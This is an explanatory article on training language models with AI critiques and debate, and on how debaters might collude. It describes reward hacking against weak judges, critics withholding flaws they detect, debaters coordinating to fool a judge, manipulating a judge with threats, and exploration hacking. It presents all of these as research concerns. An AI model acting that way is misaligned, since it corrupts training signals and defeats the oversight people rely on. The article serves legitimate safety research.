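# AI critiques as a training signal, and the risk of collusion between debaters

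## Critics, debaters and judges in AI training

Developers train large language models partly by having a judge, either a person or another AI model, rate their answers, and then adjusting the models to produce answers more like those rated highly. Since 2018 researchers have studied adding another model, the critic, which describes what is wrong with an answer before the judge decides. A judge who could not have found an error alone may still recognise it once it is pointed out. This depends on the critic pointing out the error. If the critic and the answering model act together against the judge, which researchers call collusion, the criticism is of little use and may do harm.

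### Learning from a verdict

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a prompt. Each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people or from a reward model that has learned to imitate people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward is a language model's judgment of the response.

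Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the answer with an answer key or run the code against tests. But most of what people want from AI systems has no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality and open-ended research as examples in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post introducing the research paper of the same title. Even coding is only partly checkable, since code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

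The judge in such cases is often weaker than the model it rates. When the judge is a person, models come to do things the judge cannot evaluate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. A milder form of the problem already appears in ordinary training data. Critic models trained at OpenAI found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", as reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

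When the judge is a model, it will probably be older than the model being trained. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use the current generation of AI systems to judge the training of the next. Even if the two models start out equally capable, only the one in training is learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a fixed judge that could solve about two thirds of their maths problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

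A weak judge makes systematic mistakes, and training reinforces behavior that benefits from them. If a judge tends to believe solutions that sound confident, for example, the algorithm reinforces confidence whether or not the solutions are right. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the model learns to exploit errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. It can happen without the model planning to cheat. Kenton and colleagues could detect it because they had an answer key that the judge could not see; a developer without the key would have seen only the reward. When they trained a model against the judge with no critic, the model's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate.

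### A wrong answer with one hidden flaw

One example from that training run is a solution to the following problem. During the day, a boss gives a secretary nine letters to type, numbered 1 to 9 and delivered in that order, placing each one on top of the pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders might the secretary type whatever remains after lunch?

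The model reasoned as follows. Each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. Letter 9 then arrives on top, and the secretary works down from there, so each pile produces exactly one order and the answer is 128. The judge repeated these steps approvingly and accepted the answer.

The solution's arithmetic is fine, but its answer is wrong because it assumes, without saying so, that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. The secretary might have finished it in the morning, or the boss might not deliver it until later in the afternoon. Suppose letters 5 and 2 are left over. The model counted only the order 9-5-2, but 5-9-2, 5-2-9, and 5-2 with letter 9 already done are also possible. In general, if *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 orders instead of one, and adding these up over all 128 piles gives 704.

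The *proposer* is the model that wrote the solution. The *judge* is the human or weaker model whose verdict becomes the reward, and here it rewarded a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) regard rewarding a wrong answer as more damaging than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

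A *critic* is a second model that reads the solution and comments on it. A good *critique* in this case could be a single sentence saying that the order 5-9-2 is possible and the solution does not count it. The judge can use this without knowing how to reach 704. It only needs to check one order against the rules of the office, which is far easier than finding the hidden assumption in a page of otherwise sound reasoning. A critique can also be wrong. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, so a judge who believed every objection would be no better off.

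The usual baseline for measuring a critic's contribution is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge without an opponent. The term comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so it may have to defend an answer that contradicts its own conclusion. This was a deliberately pessimistic picture of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell true from false and training produces models that merely sound truthful. In another version, open consultancy, the proposer defends the answer it actually gave. Elasky and colleagues prefer this baseline because any rival method looks good when compared with a consultant that is forced to lie.

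Consultancy is also close to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the ordinary situation, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, as having this same structure.

In *debate*, two models argue before the judge and earn reward for winning. They may defend different answers, such as 128 and 704, or one may propose a solution while the other criticises it. Both models are called *debaters* in either arrangement. They are often the same model given two sets of instructions. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both parts, with private reasoning that neither the other player nor the judge could read.

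### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A critic tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Another approach is to train the stronger model on the verdicts as they are and hope that it becomes more accurate than they are. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out to measure how often this happens. They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels.

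The large model could have copied its supervisor's mistakes. Instead it consistently did better than its supervisor, an effect that Burns and colleagues named *weak-to-strong generalization*. Their explanation is that a large model already knows a good deal about the task from its earlier training, so that imperfect labels need only bring the knowledge out. To say how much better it did, they defined the *performance gap recovered*:

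performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same large model trained on correct ones. If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap between them, and a student that scores 60 or less has recovered none of it.

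On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. It did much worse at reward modelling for ChatGPT, which means learning to predict how people would rate a chatbot's responses. This is discouraging because judges used in AI training have to rate responses.

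Recovering a large percentage of the gap can mean only a small improvement, and authors choose their own endpoints for the gap. Kenton and colleagues report that debate training recovered 45 per cent of the gap, but their lower endpoint is a model trained by a judge without a critic, not the weak supervisor. That model was correct 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for debate training and 77.3 per cent for training on the answer key, so the 45 per cent amounts to about two percentage points.

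Improving the oversight signal through debate can be combined with understanding and controlling how models generalize, since better labels leave fewer errors for generalization to correct. Google DeepMind's strategy paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts more hope in the former, citing debate's theoretical properties.

### The debate game of 2018

Those theoretical properties go back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the game it proposes, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins and the other loses, a rule meant partly to keep them from colluding. Neither agent is assigned a false answer to defend, and both may give the same answer. In the office problem, both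 could answer 704 and compete to explain it better. The proposal depends on the claim, which the paper presents as empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly.

A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous, because the debaters follow only the line of argument they disagree about until they reach something the judge can check. In 2018 language models were too weak to test this in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Their judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two agents chose the pixels in turn, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance, the honest agent won 88.9 per cent of the time. This was a toy case in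 which one side was honest by design and neither could misreport a pixel, whereas debaters using language can make false statements.

### Training a model and checking one

Debate has two uses, and collusion matters differently in each. The first is to supply rewards during training, with no debate afterward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer after deployment, since the critic and any later rounds were there to make the reward accurate. A user with the office problem would see a solution but no objections to it. Irving and colleagues had the same plan, in which the trained agents state their answers and the game can stop there.

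The second use is to check a finished model. The model proposes an action or an answer, a critic looks for flaws in it, and a judge decides whether to allow it. A debate takes place for every proposal, and the people running it may already suspect the models of having aims of their own. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that models in this position "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They are more hopeful about training, which starts with models not yet misaligned enough to collude and tries to keep them from learning to.

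If a critic checking an AI's actions stays silent about a flaw, it lets that one action through. If it stays silent during training, a wrong answer earns a reward, which makes similar answers more likely in future, including where no critic will read them. The two uses sometimes overlap. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe, and in their plan training continues while the agent is at work.

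In the office problem, one sentence about letter 9 would have been enough to correct the judge's verdict. A critic able to solve the problem could write that sentence, but it might deliberately withhold it to avoid exposing the flaw.

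## How a critique becomes a training signal

The sentence about letter 9 can change the proposer's future answers only if it affects the calculation that updates the model's weights. Researchers have arranged this in four main ways. The judge can read the critique before labelling the answer. The proposer can use the critique to revise its answer and then train on the revision. Training can also push the proposer toward what it would have written if it had seen the critique, or the judge can write a critique itself before giving a score. Several of these methods need someone to know the right answer already, so their results provide little evidence about weak supervision, which is meant for questions where nobody does.

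### Showing the critique to the judge

Let *x* be the question, *y* the proposer's answer and *c* the critique. A judge working alone gives a verdict J(*x*, *y*), and this number is the proposer's reward. If the judge reads the critique first, the reward becomes

proposer's reward = J(*x*, *y*, *c*)

and the rest of the training stays the same. In the office problem, the reward for 128 falls from 1 to 0 if the critic mentions the order 5-9-2 and the judge accepts the point. Only the number reaches the proposer, which gets no explanation of what was wrong.

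The verdicts can also serve as labels for ordinary supervised training, as in weak-to-strong generalization. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes such a setup for science questions. One helper model is assigned to defend a proposed answer and another to challenge it. After several rounds, a weak model reads each side's final argument and decides whether the answer is valid. A stronger model then trains on those decisions instead of an answer key.

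Critiques can change a judge's labels considerably. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries by imitating human-written critiques. They then asked people to list the flaws in a summary, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. When the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, people working alone found a flaw in 54 per cent of the summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. People with the critiques found a flaw in 78 per cent and gave an average rating of 4.9.

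Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since people may accept bad objections. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers found the recorded flaw 27 per cent of the time without critiques and 45 per cent of the time with them. The writers judged about the same share of all objections valid in both cases (73 and 71 per cent). So the critiques helped people find real flaws, although readers with critiques still missed the recorded flaw more than half the time.

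McAleese and colleagues later tested their critic model, CriticGPT, which is from the GPT-4 family, on ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, people reviewed the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24 per cent of these cases, they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that it had already flagged.

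Neither team went on to train a proposer with the improved labels. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test, but it was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They noted that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases in the labels may make the training worse. Kenton and colleagues did train a proposer this way, and they also tried letting it reply to the critic. The reply helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With the ordinary judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit.

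### Training on a revised answer

A reward can tell the proposer that 128 is wrong, but a critique can tell it where to look. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, use this in a method called Critique-GRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares each one with the group. In the version they use,

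advantage = reward of the answer − average reward of the group

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from that question. This is common. The best model that Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO from one 7-billion-parameter base model still failed all four attempts on about 29 per cent of its training questions.

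Critique-GRPO handles these failures by giving the model its own wrong answer with a critique and asking for a revision. Some of the revisions then join the group, with correct ones taking priority. If seven attempts at the office problem all give 128 and one revision gives 704, the average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of 7/8 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/8. The weight update treats the revision as an answer to the question alone, without the critique, so the model learns to reach 704 without help. Extra weighting strengthens the update for the parts of the revision that the model would have been unlikely to write by itself.

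The proposer's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the answer is a first attempt or a revision. The critic receives no reward and does not learn.

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of critique on questions that their model kept failing, and explaining the errors appeared to help much more than giving the answer. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model revised it successfully on 7.05 per cent of the questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88 per cent). When another model went through the solution step by step and pointed out errors, the success rate rose to 55.37 per cent.

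They also offer a theoretical reason why a critique can be much more informative than a reward. Suppose a solution has 10 steps, with 5 options at each step. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the model may have to search through 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. If each critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, in at most about 5 × 10 = 50 attempts. If the critique also gives the correct step, about 10 attempts are enough. This argument assumes that the critique is right about where the first error is. If the critic left the error out, the model would still have to search through whole sequences.

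Critique-GRPO raised the average score of the model Qwen3-8B on eight reasoning benchmarks by about 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. A version in which the model criticised its own answers scored 16.7 percentage points higher than GRPO on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. The examination has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to five more correct answers.

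In one version of the method, a program checks each answer against an answer key and uses the result to set the reward, decide whether the model needs to revise, and produce the bare critique. The model is then learning from correct answers in the usual way, and the critiques help it find more of them. In another version, a model writes the step-by-step critique from the question and the solution alone, and its conclusion sets the reward. This could work without a key, but the critic's errors would become errors in the reward. In the comparison above, only 60 per cent of the step-by-step critiques counted as valid.

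### Learning to behave as if the critique were there

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to weak supervision in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, because their critic is weaker than the proposer. They argue that a weak model may still give useful feedback, such as pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking, even if it could neither solve the problem nor judge the complete answer. Users often give chatbots this kind of feedback.

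Before any training, Jin and colleagues tested whether a weak model's critiques help a stronger one. The strong model, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.67 per cent of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at its first attempt, while the weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40.00 per cent. When the strong model revised its answers using the weak model's critiques, its score rose to 75.00 per cent. The critic did not see the true answers, so a weaker model seems to have helped a stronger one here, but the gain was only two problems. The strong model also had a second chance at each problem, and Jin and colleagues did not compare this with letting it revise without a critique. When they allowed two or four full attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the scores with and without critiques were identical.

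Jin and colleagues used another pair of models to test the effect of bad critiques. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the strong model got at least one of sixteen attempts right on 83.84 per cent of questions without a critic and 90.40 per cent with one. They then took critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused them on the other attempts. The score fell to 83.33 per cent, slightly lower than without a critic.

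Their training method tries to make the improvement permanent through *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Here both are copies of the strong model. The teacher has the critique in its prompt and the student does not. For a solution to the office problem, the teacher might have read "check whether letter 9 always comes first" and would then assign a lower probability to the words that make this assumption. The student learns to assign similar probabilities without having seen the advice. In symbols, the training minimises

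loss = average of Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍before *t*₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₍before *t*₎) )

where π is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one), and the sum runs over every position *t* in the original answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution on the left is from the teacher's on the right, and it is 0 when they are the same. No one earns a reward in the usual sense. The student does better the more closely it matches the teacher, and the critic does not learn from the process.

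Since bad critiques do harm, the method first discards them:

keep the critique = (the revised answer is correct) × (the critique is relevant and useful)

Each factor is 1 or 0. Computing the first requires an answer key, or at least a reliable way to check answers. The key therefore determines which of the weak critic's critiques the strong model learns from, even though the critic never sees it. A developer with such a key could reward correct answers directly.

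The training had mixed results. Jin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 129 science questions and tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 38.22 per cent to a peak of 42.67, then fell to 39.26 by the end of training. They report the peak as the improvement, but they selected it using the test questions themselves. Training was more stable on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow explicit instructions, where the average rose from 61.60 to 68.74 per cent and was still 68.69 at the last measurement.

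Developers without an answer key would need another way to discard bad critiques. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter they might adapt, though on ordinary weak labels rather than critiques. Shi and colleagues had a weak model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. When Llama 3 8B supervised the 70B version on primary-school maths problems, the filter raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 7.19 to 98.56 per cent. But a weak model's answers agree mainly on easy questions. On a harder set of problems, graded for difficulty from 1 to 5, strict filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the lost questions by letting the strong model answer them after a first round of training. Filtering critiques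 by agreement would probably also remove the hard questions, where a weak judge most needs a critic.

Some methods use critiques without changing the model. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models and put critiques of them into a larger model's prompt as examples of what to avoid. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2 per cent on maths benchmarks with this method, compared with 56.3 per cent with five ordinary worked examples. They call this weak-to-strong generalization, but the weak models supplied only the mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, and only for answers already known to be wrong.

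### Reward models that explain their verdicts

In all these methods the critic and the judge can be different models. A *generative reward model* does both jobs. It reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique comparing them and then says which is better. Its preference becomes the reward for the proposer:

proposer's reward = the reward model's preference, given after its own critique

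Developers first have to train the reward model. They usually use pairs of answers where the preferred one, the *gold preference*, is already known, and give the model a reward of 1 for choosing it and 0 for choosing the other. A model can easily earn this reward for the wrong reasons, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Training then reinforces whatever critique came before the right choice. A solution to a maths problem is much less likely to reach the correct number by luck.

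Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, add a reward for the content of the critique. A helper model, trained on a limited number of human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. Another helper checks how many of these points the reward model's critique covers correctly (*m*), how many it leaves out or covers incompletely (*u*) and how many it gets wrong (*e*). The quality of the critique is then

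*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

and the reward model earns

- −1 if its output has the wrong format,
- 0 if it prefers the wrong answer,
- 1 + λ*q* if it prefers the right answer, where λ sets how much the critique counts.

With five key points, a critique that gets three right, omits one and misstates one has a *q* of 6/9, or about 0.67. An invented claim about a key point carries twice the penalty of an omission. A good critique earns nothing if the final verdict is wrong, because Li and colleagues worried that the reward model might otherwise learn to collect points for its critiques while ignoring the verdict.

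Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with human critiques. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller model chose the right answer 69.22 per cent of the time, compared with 65.93 per cent for a model rewarded for its choices alone. The figures for the larger model were 70.32 and 67.44 per cent. The critiques also became more reliable. Without a reward for critique quality, 25.8 per cent of the larger model's correct choices came with a critique that, as assessed by GPT-5.5, did not match the main arguments in a human one. Adding the reward lowered this to 17.1 per cent.

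Li and colleagues also trained proposers, which the early studies of critics had not done. They used each reward model to train a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The model scored 84.84 per cent on IFEval before training, 83.73 after training with the reward model that had learned from choices alone, and 87.06 after training with EnGRICH. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the scores were 15.24 before training, 19.19 with the simpler reward model and 21.43 with EnGRICH. Better critiques apparently led to better rewards, as McAleese and colleagues had assumed. However, gold preferences were available for every pair, so the experiment did not test how a reward model would learn to criticise answers that its trainers cannot compare.

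### What the critic is rewarded for

An untrained critic will only be as good as the model it started from. To train it, developers must decide what counts as a good critique. Saunders and colleagues avoided the question by having their models imitate human critiques, but this limits the critic to flaws people can already see. They also found that a model may recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

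To measure this, they trained the same model to do three tasks: write an answer, say whether an answer has a flaw, and state the flaw. In the office problem, the model might assign a high probability to 128 being wrong and still not produce the counterexample 5-9-2. Because one model learned all three tasks, a difference in performance between the tasks could not come from one model knowing more than another. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiquing catching up with the ability to tell good answers from bad. They concluded that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. These models had learned by imitation, and their training did not reward them for omitting flaws. A critic can therefore omit a flaw it detects without intending to hide it, which makes deliberate omission harder to identify.

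**Finding planted errors.** McAleese and colleagues created errors so that they could check whether the critic found them. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several model-written critiques of the altered code alongside one made from their own description. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly:

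critic's reward = predicted human rating of the critique

The planted bug gives the raters something definite to check. Without it, they may not notice what a critique has missed or be able to tell whether an obscure objection is right. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critiques were good, so the reward model had less to learn from. To make the bugs harder to find, they asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries.

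CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that had occurred naturally, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. Its invented bugs were partly a matter of length, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

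reward model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

but they did not know which balance would be best for training a proposer. People working together with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

This reward strongly encourages the critic to look for planted bugs, and developers need to know only which errors they added, not the correct answer to the original task. It does not guarantee that the critic will search thoroughly for other errors. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search over candidates sometimes gave less complete critiques than ordinary ChatGPT. It had become more cautious, making fewer false claims but also missing more bugs. ChatGPT's longer training may explain part of the difference, since CriticGPT made fewer false claims and missed fewer bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

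**Improving the revision.** Instead of asking whether a critique looks good, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, ask whether it leads to a better answer. For each critique, the model that wrote the original answer produces five revisions. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped the second time because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0:

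critic's reward = average score of the revisions against the original answer

Seven wins, two ties and a loss would give the critic a reward of 0.8. Training is then meant to multiply each critique's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). A smaller β makes the critic favour the most useful critiques more strongly.

With critiques from an untrained LLaMA-2-7B, the revisions scored 70.8 per cent against the original answers. Training the critic raised this to 81.1 per cent. When Yu and colleagues instead trained it on a judge's direct preferences between critiques, the revisions scored only 72.3 per cent. The two methods also differed in the training algorithm and the number of judgments used, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole difference. When the models revised their own answers without a critic, the revisions scored 72.6 per cent. Most of the apparent value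 of a critique thus came from having a second try, and the five trained critics added between 6 and 12 points.

The reward encourages a critic to mention every flaw the proposer can fix. It gives no credit for pointing out a serious flaw the proposer cannot fix, even though that information would be useful to a judge. Yu and colleagues did not use correct answers to compute the reward. However, their judge during training was Qwen-2.5-72B, much larger than any of the critics (7 to 13 billion parameters), so the supervision was not weak. With a weak judge, the same reward would favour critiques that lead to revisions the judge rates higher, even if they are no better.

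**Matching known answers.** Where there is a key, developers can also reward the critic for reaching the right verdict:

critic's reward = 1 if its verdict on the answer matches the key, otherwise 0

Generative reward models usually learn this way, which gives the critic almost no incentive to be thorough. A critic that outputs "128 is wrong" earns the full reward even if it omits letter 9 or criticizes arithmetic that is correct. The additional reward in EnGRICH addresses this by penalizing omissions and mistakes, but it requires human critiques as well as gold preferences.

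**Persuading the judge.** The last option is to reward the critic for its effect on the verdict. If the verdict is a number between 0 and 1, the simplest rule is

critic's reward = 1 − J(*x*, *y*, *c*)

so that the critic gains what the proposer loses, as in a constant-sum debate. No answer key is needed, which makes this the most natural choice for questions that nobody can answer. The critic has a reason to attack, but it has that reason even when the answer is correct. It also has little reason to be complete: if one objection is enough to have an answer rejected, a second adds nothing, and a false objection earns as much as a true one if the judge believes it. The reward works only if true objections tend to persuade the judge more than false ones.

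In these studies, none of the critics trained or prompted to find flaws had an incentive to stay silent. Saunders and colleagues' models imitated people looking for errors, and CriticGPT received more reward when it found them. Yu and colleagues rewarded better revisions, while Li and colleagues reduced the reward for each missing point. The critics in the experiments by Zhang, Jin and their colleagues received no reward for their critiques. The improvements therefore came from critics that had, at worst, no incentive either way. None of the experiments included a critic that received a share of the proposer's reward and would therefore gain from staying silent about letter 9.

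## What counts as collusion between debaters

Suppose the critic reads the solution that gives 128 and replies that it finds no error. It may have missed the problem with letter 9, or it may have noticed it and kept quiet to help the proposer. The judge reads the same reply in both cases. Missing a flaw is not collusion, however harmful, so a definition of collusion has to depend partly on facts that may not be in the transcript.

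### Three conditions

Two debaters collude when their behaviour meets all of these conditions:

- *Coordination.* Each debater acts as it does because the other goes along with it, and would act differently if the other did not.
- *Purpose.* The behaviour serves something the debaters pursue, such as reward, and is not simply the task the designer set them.
- *Harm.* The judge's verdicts are less accurate than they would be if both debaters did their assigned jobs as well as they could.

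The conditions adapt the usual definition of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines it as several actors coordinating to depart from rules or norms and gaining an advantage at the expense of others. In the office problem, all three conditions would hold if the proposer submitted 128 because this critic lets such answers pass, the critic let it pass because the proposer does the same when they swap roles, both earned more reward this way, and the judge accepted a wrong answer as a result.

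Debaters can coordinate without discussing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. This could apply to debaters, which are often copies of one model. Training could also produce cooperation without this reasoning if going easy on the other debater kept earning reward.

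Judge hacking doesn't count as collusion because it needs only one debater. If the proposer presents 128 so confidently that the judge ignores an honest objection, the proposer has exploited the judge without the critic's help. Kovařík and Carey (2019) call this manipulation in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of debate. They suggest that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater could never carry them out, as long as the judge believes it could.

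A shared blind spot involves no coordination between debaters. Two models that learned from similar material may both assume that letter 9 comes first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a common cause, as well as communication, can correlate two systems' decisions, and that correlation alone does not show they are working together. A critic with a blind spot would miss the flaw no matter who wrote the solution. How often models share errors is an empirical question.

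In exploration hacking, a single model avoids the behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce. A critic that can find hidden assumptions might never mention one during training, so the algorithm has no such critique to reward and the critic doesn't change. It would withhold these critiques whichever model proposed the solution. Exploration hacking is harder to distinguish from collusion when one model plays both parts, because withholding critiques then also lets the model's own wrong solutions earn reward. A developer could check whether the model critiques its own solutions differently from those of an unrelated model.

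Debaters may even leave out the same facts because they are competing. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, slightly simplified, the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on. Each debater can reveal two facts, and does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate. Odd and even remain equally likely until the judge knows the position of all three switches. Neither debater can reveal all three alone, and the one that would lose from the truth can use its turns to reveal irrelevant facts. Each debater's best answer is therefore "50 per cent", although the truth is either 0 or 100. They are not colluding, because each would give this useless answer whatever the other answered.

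Debaters are not colluding when they cooperate in a way the designer wants, as when a critic helps the proposer revise its solution in Critique-GRPO. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) excludes such cooperation by defining collusion as secret collaboration that gets around the designer's rules or intended objectives. The word "intended" matters because a designer can reward something without wanting it. If the reward rule favors both debaters whenever they agree, a critic that stays silent to get the reward is still colluding. But if the designer tells them to write a joint explanation and the judge does worse with it, the problem is the instructions rather than collusion.

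Requiring a purpose also excludes harmful accidents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Neither seller was likely to profit from this.

Two debaters that both answer 704 and agree about why have not misled anyone, so the harm condition excludes their agreement. Whether a critic's silence is harmful depends on what it is compared with. In the office problem, the judge accepted 128 when there was no critic, so a silent critic leaves that verdict unchanged. But silence does harm compared with reporting what the critic finds, which is why the condition refers to debaters doing their jobs.

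Silence can also leave the judge worse off than having no critic. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and an honest critic finds a flaw in 80 per cent of the wrong ones and never objects to a right one. If this critic stays silent, the probability that the answer is right is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If a colluding critic never objects, its silence carries no information and the probability is still 0.5, but a judge who trusts the critic will continue to believe it is 0.83.

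### How economists and AI researchers define it

Economists study collusion mainly among firms that keep prices high. In explicit collusion the firms communicate, for example at secret meetings. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a group of firms to coordinate without an explicit agreement and so raise their profits at the expense of consumers. According to de Bijl's *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, a post on the Dutch competition authority's website, the firms need not even intend to coordinate. They watch each other's behaviour and understand that higher prices benefit them all. Software may also be able to learn tacit collusion. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*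 cites as strong evidence of learned collusion.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *OECD workshop addresses algorithms and collusion issues* explains that competition law traditionally requires proof of direct or indirect contact between firms to find an illegal agreement, and that it normally doesn't cover tacit collusion. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* argues that pricing programs that collude without human intervention do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements.

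The distinction between tacit and explicit collusion matters less in debate than in court, because a developer needs to know whether a reward is accurate, and a wrong reward reinforces the same wrong answer whether or not the debaters exchanged messages. The three conditions therefore cover both kinds of collusion. They also cover debaters whose goals match from the start, unlike those of firms in a market, which usually have an incentive to undercut each other.

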